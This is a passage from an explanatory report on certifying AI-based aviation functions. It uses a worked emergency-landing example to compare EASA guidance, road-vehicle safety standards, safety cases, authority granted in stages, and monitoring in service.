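EASA requires developers to describe what happens when the system leaves its intended conditions, including its fallback. For the emergency-landing function, conventional software could switch off the learned monitor when smoke blocks the camera. This is safe because the monitor can only make the question come earlier, so losing it only delays the question. But the monitor may then be unavailable in the emergencies where a faster response would help most.

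EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that a second proposal, due in 2026, is to apply the framework to individual areas of aviation. The specifications cover Level 1 and Level 2, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, so they exclude systems that act without human oversight. The proposed Issue 03 of EASA's concept paper is therefore the closer guide for a Level 3 function, although it is draft guidance with no legal force.

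### Road-vehicle standards

Carmakers split safety assessment between two standards. ISO 26262 covers hazards from electronic systems that malfunction, such as a sensor that sends a false signal. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards from systems that work as designed but aren't good enough for the situation, or that people misuse in foreseeable ways. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian had no faulty sensor, so an analyst would need ISO 21448 to find that hazard.

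Under ISO 26262, analysts rate each hazard for severity (1 to 3), exposure (1 to 4) and controllability (1 to 3). Exposure is how common the driving situation is, and controllability is how well the driver or others could avoid harm, with 3 the worst. The sum of the three ratings determines how rigorous the development must be. A total of 7 gives level A, the least demanding, and 10 gives level D, the most demanding. Totals below 7 need only ordinary quality management.

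Consider a car that stops itself if the driver loses consciousness. These ratings are illustrative.

| Hazard | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The driver is unconscious and the car doesn't stop | 3 | 1 | 3 | A |
| The car stops on a motorway although the driver is healthy, and few drivers can prevent it | 3 | 4 | 3 | D |
| The same unneeded stop, but nearly all drivers can prevent it | 3 | 4 | 1 | B |

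The standard is stricter about unneeded stops than missed ones, because motorway driving is common and unconscious drivers are rare. Engineers usually treat airbags the same way, with stricter requirements against inflating by mistake than against failing to inflate. This part of the standard suits emergency systems well.

Controllability is harder to transfer. The best rating requires that at least 99% of drivers can avoid harm, and the middle rating at least 90%. A developer who assumes that drivers will cope can move the unneeded stop from level D to level B and avoid a lot of work. Boeing's assumptions about pilots had a similar effect on the 737 MAX.

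For the middle controllability rating, the standard accepts a test in which all 20 participants succeed. That result shows with 95% confidence that at least about 85% of drivers would cope, which is less than the 90% in the rating's definition. Even the 85% will be too high unless the participants are surprised and as busy as real drivers. If the driver is unconscious, they can't control the situation at all, so any controllability counted towards the rating has to come from other road users.

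ISO 21448 deals with the driver more broadly. Analysts have to consider drivers who misunderstand the system or rely on it too much, and whether those drivers could still prevent harm. Under this standard, developers classify situations as known or unknown and as safe or hazardous, rather than assigning levels from A to D. They look for *triggering conditions*, such as low sun, that make the system behave dangerously, and try to reduce both known and unknown hazards until the remaining risk is acceptable.

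This fits learned systems much better than a search for broken parts. But developers must still justify what risk is acceptable and how much testing is enough under the standard, and nobody can directly measure how many unknown hazards remain. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on AI in road vehicles to both standards. It helps developers organise their evidence but doesn't provide the missing data on emergencies.

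### Adapting existing practice or replacing part of it

Aviation regulators mostly want to adapt their existing assurance frameworks. EASA lists "adapting assurance frameworks" among the main challenges its guidance addresses. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance likewise proposes working within the existing system and proceeding step by step, using experience from lower-risk applications.

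They have a good case. Most of the emergency-landing function is ordinary equipment for which the existing methods work. Those methods also have a long service record, which a new framework would lack. The existing methods also allow for uncertain numbers. If a developer can't confirm an assumption that matters to the result, the FAA asks for extra caution in the analysis or design, or for evidence that the conclusion doesn't depend on the assumption.

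Starting with lower-risk uses would teach regulators how to manage data and updates, but not how learned systems behave in emergencies. An AI that suggests radio frequencies could work well for ten years without showing how a related system would judge whether a pilot is unconscious.

In *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation*, Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij (2026) call for larger changes. They point out that fault trees and failure modes and effects analysis were first developed for physical parts that break, and that both have known limits when applied to software, AI and people. In their view, conventional hazard assessment produces requirements but can't show in detail whether the finished operation is safe. Safety depends on how the AI interacts with people, procedures and other systems, not on the AI alone.

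Their alternative is a seven-step cycle that designers repeat as a system matures. It assesses critical scenarios in ten areas, including safety, security and human factors, and rates each area as acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable. They illustrated it with an AI that helps air traffic controllers sequence aircraft. That system was still in development, so the example shows that people can use the method, but not that it finds dangers other methods miss. The method also allows a "tolerable" rating because of trade-offs with other areas, such as efficiency. An assessor of an emergency function should be wary of accepting a weaker safety rating for that reason.

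Preston and colleagues make the related criticism that safety assurance often concentrates on technical measures such as overall performance. They reviewed 22 demonstration projects on AI and autonomous systems and found that only one, on AI in an ambulance service, used a method to study the wider work system. They want developers to consider staffing, workload and how people's jobs will change. Their university has also developed methods for building a safety case for a learned component and for the whole autonomous system, so they are mostly adding to existing practice.

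The critics are right about the parts of established practice that depend on a failure probability for a learned model or a reliable response from a person. Those parts need to be replaced with error rates for each condition, surprise trials, and designs that tolerate a wrong answer from the model. The critics have a weaker case against severity classes, the rule that no single failure may be catastrophic, and the search for common causes of failure, because none of these requires the assessor to know how often the model is wrong.

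| Comparison | Transfers | Transfers with changes | Does not transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical limits | Severity classes, the ban on single catastrophic failures, limits for hardware | Limits on unneeded interventions, with error rates for each condition | One overall failure rate for a learned model |
| Nuclear risk assessment | Trees of events, the search for common causes, a backup of a different kind | Estimated frequencies of emergencies, with wide margins | The assumption that two learned models fail independently, or a β taken from hardware |
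| Safer than a human | A healthy pilot as the standard for unneeded interventions | Reference models, where people agree on the right response | Averages over routine operation |
| Proven in use | Records of unchanged hardware in similar use | Quiet hours as evidence on unneeded interventions by the same version | Quiet hours as evidence on missed interventions |
| Learning assurance | A declared domain and traceable data | Coverage of the combinations that emergencies cause | Evidence from inside the domain, applied outside it |
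| Road-vehicle standards | Separate ratings for missed and unneeded interventions, the search for triggering conditions | Controllability ratings, after trials with surprised and busy people | Credit for action by an incapacitated person |

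## Deciding, limiting authority and monitoring in service

After the assessor sets aside invalid comparisons, the remaining evidence is uneven. It may include thousands of simulated landings but only a few dozen trials with surprised pilots, and some rates may never have been measured. The assessor has to decide whether this evidence is enough to give the system authority to act on its own, and how much.

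### Assembling the safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer starts with one main claim and divides it into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly. The main claim should specify the version, the authority and the operational domain. "Version 3 may land a single-pilot aircraft after an unanswered question, and this lowers the total risk" is specific enough to disprove, but "The function is safe" is too vague.

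The main claim in a safety case can be much less certain than any of the smaller claims it depends on, because doubts about them add up. If it depends on five claims, and each has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 25%.

People who prepare a safety case may look only for evidence that supports it, a danger Leveson has warned about. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was safe. One remedy is to pay someone independent to write the case against approval, and to require the developer to answer it.

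Some gaps in the evidence should block approval, while others should only reduce the benefit that the developer can claim.

| Claim about the emergency-landing function | Main evidence | What to do without that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and assessor agreed beforehand on what counts as a needed intervention | A definition dated before the tests | Block, because nobody can count the errors |
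| No single event can make the function kill a healthy pilot | Hazard analysis, fault injection | Block |
| Unneeded interventions are rare enough | Shadow operation, surprise trials | Block any action on the function's own authority |
| Healthy pilots can cancel in time | Surprise trials with every alarm sounding | Block, unless the function is safe when nobody cancels |
| The installed version is the tested one, and someone can withdraw its authority | Version records, a practice withdrawal | Block |
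| The function detects most emergencies | Simulation, hospital recordings | Assume a low detection rate |
| Interventions succeed when the emergency corrupts the inputs | Fault injection, records of past emergencies | Assume a low success rate |

The claims that block approval are mostly about harm to people who were safe before the function acted. If the developer overestimates how many pilots can cancel the function, it kills more healthy pilots than expected, whereas an overestimated detection rate only means that it saves fewer people than promised. People also die if approval is blocked for a function that would have worked, which is a good reason not to demand certainty about its benefits.

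### Completing the example

The first estimate of the function's benefit used a success rate *s* of 0.97 and a 30% chance *u* that a healthy pilot fails to cancel. Emergencies that corrupt the inputs lowered *s* to 0.70, and many simultaneous alarms raised *u* to 0.80. With both changes, the number of fatal accidents per million flight hours is

R = (0.05 × 0.9) + (0.95 × 0.30) + (10 × 0.80 × 0.05) = 0.045 + 0.285 + 0.40 = 0.73

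Without the function it is 0.90.

| | u = 0.30 | u = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| s = 0.97 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| s = 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.73 |

The function now reduces fatal accidents by 19% instead of 75%. It prevents 0.57 of them per million hours but causes 0.40, or seven for every ten it prevents. Anyone who considers a death caused more than 1.4 times as bad as a death not prevented would reject it. The break-even rate of unneeded interventions falls from about 55 per million hours to

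0.95 × (0.9 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.80 × 0.05) ≈ 14

This is close to the assumed rate of ten. The benefit would also disappear if emergencies were 30% rarer than assumed, or if an uncancelled intervention killed the pilot 7% of the time instead of 5%.

The function is worthwhile in all four cells of the table, but there is little support for the values of *s* and *u*. The more favourable value of each describes calm conditions, with a healthy aircraft or a quiet cockpit. If one is too optimistic, the other probably is too, so the assessor shouldn't treat the bottom right cell as an unlikely worst case. The function may save lives, but nobody has shown that it does, so it shouldn't be allowed to land an aircraft on its own authority.

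The next step is to make the decision depend less on the weak numbers. The value of 0.80 is based on pilots having ten seconds to cancel. After that, the function flies level for 25 seconds, which is usually harmless if there is no high ground or traffic ahead. If pilots can also cancel during those 25 seconds, they have 35 seconds in total, and the same calculation gives a *u* of about 0.05 even with many alarms, which lowers R to 0.35. If a fifth of pilots never work out what is happening, *u* is about 0.24 and R is 0.45.

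A trial can distinguish between these possibilities. Suppose the assessor accepts at most one fatal accident caused by the system for every ten it prevents. With *s* at 0.70, *u* must then be below 11.4%. If 25 busy and surprised private pilots all cancelled in time, the developer could claim with 95% confidence that *u* is below this limit. If a fifth of pilots never understood the situation, the chance of all 25 cancelling in time would be about one in 900.

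Measuring *s* is harder, because more simulated landings won't show how often real emergencies corrupt the inputs. But uncertainty about *s* matters less once *u* is low. With *u* at 11.4%, R would be about 0.50 even if half of all emergencies corrupted the inputs. The developer should therefore improve and test cancelling first, and search the records of past emergencies in the meantime.

### Increasing authority in stages

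An assessor who isn't ready to approve the full function can still approve a smaller one. Eding Yi of the University of Hong Kong argues in the World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026) that aviation must both certify intelligent machines and define the authority under which they operate. If authority increases in stages, each stage can supply evidence for the next.

| Stage | What the function does | Evidence needed to begin | Reasons to go back |
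|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow operation | Runs on live data but shows and controls nothing | A full specification, simulator results, proof that it can't affect other equipment | Any effect on other equipment |
| Advice | Asks the pilot the question and recommends an airport | An acceptable number of questions in shadow operation, trials with misleading advice | Pilots ignore the question or follow bad advice |
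| Action with a cancel window | Warns, waits, then lands the aircraft | Surprise trials, fault injection, answers from the advice stage, a tested fallback | A healthy pilot's death, too many unneeded interventions, any action outside the domain |
| Action without a cancel window | Acts at once | Proof that a person would be too slow, and a much lower rate of unneeded interventions | Any unneeded action that endangers the aircraft |

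*Shadow operation* reveals ordinary mistakes well. If the function silently chose an airport every ten minutes, 1,000 aircraft would produce 1.8 million choices in a year, which the developer could compare with records of closed runways and bad weather. But shadow operation can't show whether pilots would answer the question, because they never see it. It also provides little evidence about missed emergencies, since 1,000 aircraft would probably have none in a year.

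The advice stage fills one of these gaps. If the question appears once every 100 hours, it will appear 3,000 times a year across the same aircraft. If healthy pilots answered every time, this would support a rate of unanswered questions below one in 1,000, which the function needs to keep unneeded interventions below ten per million hours. Pilots may ignore the question more often when they know that nothing will happen, so a low rate of unanswered questions is more convincing evidence than a high one. A high rate would call for more surprise trials.

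Some learned systems have started by giving advice. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins chose this task because a mistake would do little harm. It gave the FAA details of the network, its training data and its test results, and the two agreed on how such evidence could satisfy the existing rules. Cofer works for Collins, so this isn't an independent account. The agreement helps later developers with paperwork and data, but it isn't evidence that a similar network could recognise an unconscious pilot.

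Authority can also grow within the third stage. At first, the function could land the aircraft only when someone presses the button, because then it doesn't have to judge the pilot's condition. Next, it could hold the aircraft level after an unanswered question, and only later land it in that situation.

The last stage should cover only actions that can't wait, such as levelling the wings near the ground. A cancel window would be useless there, but without one almost every unneeded intervention is carried out in full. If *u* is 1 and *s* is 0.70, the break-even rate is about 11 per million hours. Automatic landing doesn't need this stage, since waiting a minute after a warning rarely makes an airport unreachable.

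Going slowly allows some fatal accidents that the later stages would prevent, because the early stages do nothing for an unconscious pilot. For 1,000 aircraft, each year of delay allows between 0.05 and 0.2 such accidents, depending on which values of *s* and *u* are right. For 20,000 aircraft, it allows between one and four. Delay therefore does little harm in a small fleet, and a large fleet collects the evidence faster.

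The developer and the assessor should write down the conditions for returning the system to an advisory role before service begins, when nobody yet has a result to defend. A limit of ten unneeded interventions per million hours allows an average of three a year among 1,000 aircraft. At that rate, seven or more would occur in only about 3% of years, so seven would be a reasonable point at which to return to advice. But even if the true rate were 14 per million hours, at which the function does no good under the pessimistic values, this rule would trigger a return in only about one year in seven, so the assessor also needs earlier warning signs.

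### EASA's proposals and the pilots' objection

EASA has proposed rules for the lower levels of authority and draft guidance for the highest. It published the proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

EASA told Halldale that it would deliberately limit, at first, how critical an AI system's task may be. It would also not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in service. Developers would train new versions offline and introduce them through controlled, documented changes. Organisations would have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records.

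The June 2026 draft, Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, covers Level 3, where EASA expects the human user to be "either remotely present, or not present during the operation". A blog post about the draft's opening chapters, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, describes two forms of oversight for this level. In remote oversight, a person steps in only when the system raises an alert. In delegated oversight, a separate automated system monitors the operation. Remote oversight would need enough staff to handle a surge of alerts, and the monitoring system in delegated oversight would need its own sensors.

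The blog also describes a credit for *net safety benefit*. If an AI system makes operations safer overall, EASA could lower the system's required assurance level by one step, though never for the most catastrophic failure conditions or below a fixed minimum. The credit is provisional. EASA acknowledged in its September paper that some AI applications bring a demonstrable safety benefit, but it didn't mention this reduction and wrote that AI "cannot lower safety expectations".

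The idea has some merit, because an assessment that gives no credit for the people a system saves can keep out one that would save many lives. But less rigorous development would probably allow more mistakes. In the invented example, unneeded interventions could increase more than fivefold before the benefit disappeared if the optimistic values are right, but by only just over 40% if the pessimistic ones are. A regulator should therefore calculate the credit from pessimistic values and apply it only to the parts of a system that can't harm a healthy pilot. The credit could also bring some learned components within the assurance levels that EASA currently accepts, so the choice of values could determine whether a component is allowed.

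The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that at AI's current level of maturity, it would caution against any framework that could be read as granting AI operational authority, "even limited", where safety is critical. It considers systems unsuitable for such tasks if nobody can follow their reasoning. It also warns that a system may produce a made-up answer at the edge of its operational domain without alerting the user.

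EASA replies, in effect, that oversight should depend on the risk. It classifies systems by their authority, lets low-risk uses advance faster and demands more from critical ones. EASA also argues that a person placed "in the loop" must also have a workable role, with training, alerts and a way to recover. In *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility*, EASA software expert Guillaume Soudain told Aviation Week that no level would fully escape human oversight, since people must oversee the design even when nobody can override the system in flight.

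The pilots' association is right that overseeing a system's design can't replace having someone who can respond to events the designers didn't foresee. But the association also wants AI to meet the same standards as any other aircraft system, and regulators already let conventional systems such as Autoland act without a pilot's approval. The association could answer that engineers can inspect the rules those systems follow. That difference is a good reason not to let a learned model make the final decision, but a weaker reason to rule out every system that contains one.

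The developer of the emergency-landing function could avoid most of this dispute by seeking approval for the conventional parts first and running the learned monitor in shadow operation. This is possible because the monitor can only cause pilots to be asked the question earlier. Without it, pilots would wait longer for the question in some emergencies, but no learned component would have any authority.

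Approval of the complete system could take much longer. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flying school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035 and expects approvals at Level 3B in 2050. Industry standards may arrive sooner. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a set of workshop slides, lists ED-324/ARP6983, a joint standard from EUROCAE and SAE, for publication at the end of 2026.

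### What to record in service

Approval rests on estimates, and service records can show which of them were wrong.

| What to record | Details | What it helps to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Every activation | Trigger, software version, sensor data from the minutes before, outcome | Unneeded interventions and the success rate |
| Every cancellation | Time taken, alarms sounding, the pilot's explanation | The chance that a pilot fails to cancel |
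| Every known missed event | Accident reports, lost radio contact, medical findings | The detection rate |
| Near misses | Questions answered in the last ten seconds, scores just below the threshold | Errors that may soon become more common |
| Use | Hours flown with the function on and off | The rate of every event above |

People independent of the developer should judge whether each activation was needed, using the definition from the safety case. The record should include the pilot's explanation because, as in the King Air landing, the aircraft's data can't show whether the pilot chose not to cancel or was unable to.

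Missed events are the hardest to find, because a function that fails to detect an emergency doesn't log one. The developer has to search outside sources for them and include cases in which the pilot recovered and landed normally. If the developer counts only crashes, it will probably overestimate the detection rate.

*Drift* is a gradual change in the data a system receives or in how well it performs. It can happen as cameras age or pilots buy new headsets and sunglasses. Drift can be detected much sooner from frequent events than from rare ones. If the function's question started to appear every 80 hours instead of every 100, 1,000 aircraft flying a total of 25,000 hours in a month would produce about 312 questions instead of 250. That increase is nearly four times the normal random variation. Unneeded interventions might rise from 0.25 a month to 0.31, which nobody would notice. A fall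 in the number of questions also deserves attention, because the monitor may have stopped recognising drowsy pilots.

Each model update should go through shadow operation before it gets the old version's authority. The developer can run both versions on the same recordings and review only the cases where they differ. If they disagree on 40 of 3,000 questions, experts can study all 40 in a few days. The recordings may not include rare conditions, however. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that under EASA's guidance, a change to the computer that runs the model also requires the developer to analyze what to check again, because the earlier certification doesn't carry over automatically.

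Operators' behaviour can change even if the system stays the same. If the typical time to answer the question falls from eight seconds to three, pilots may be typing the number without thinking about their own condition. More pilots may switch the function off after a false alarm, and others may fly when they are ill because they expect it to rescue them. With the pessimistic values, a 50% increase in emergencies would bring R back to about 0.90, the rate before anyone installed the function. The developer should therefore survey pilots and compare their health and flying habits with those of similar pilots without the function.

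Much of this evidence records people at work. The European Cockpit Association wants such data protected from commercial exploitation and from use in punishing pilots, and it wants pilots to give collective consent. These safeguards would also help the assessor, because pilots who expect to be blamed have a reason to switch off the camera or leave out why they cancelled. Investigators still need the full recording after a serious accident, so the developer and the pilots should agree before service begins on who may see it and for what purpose.
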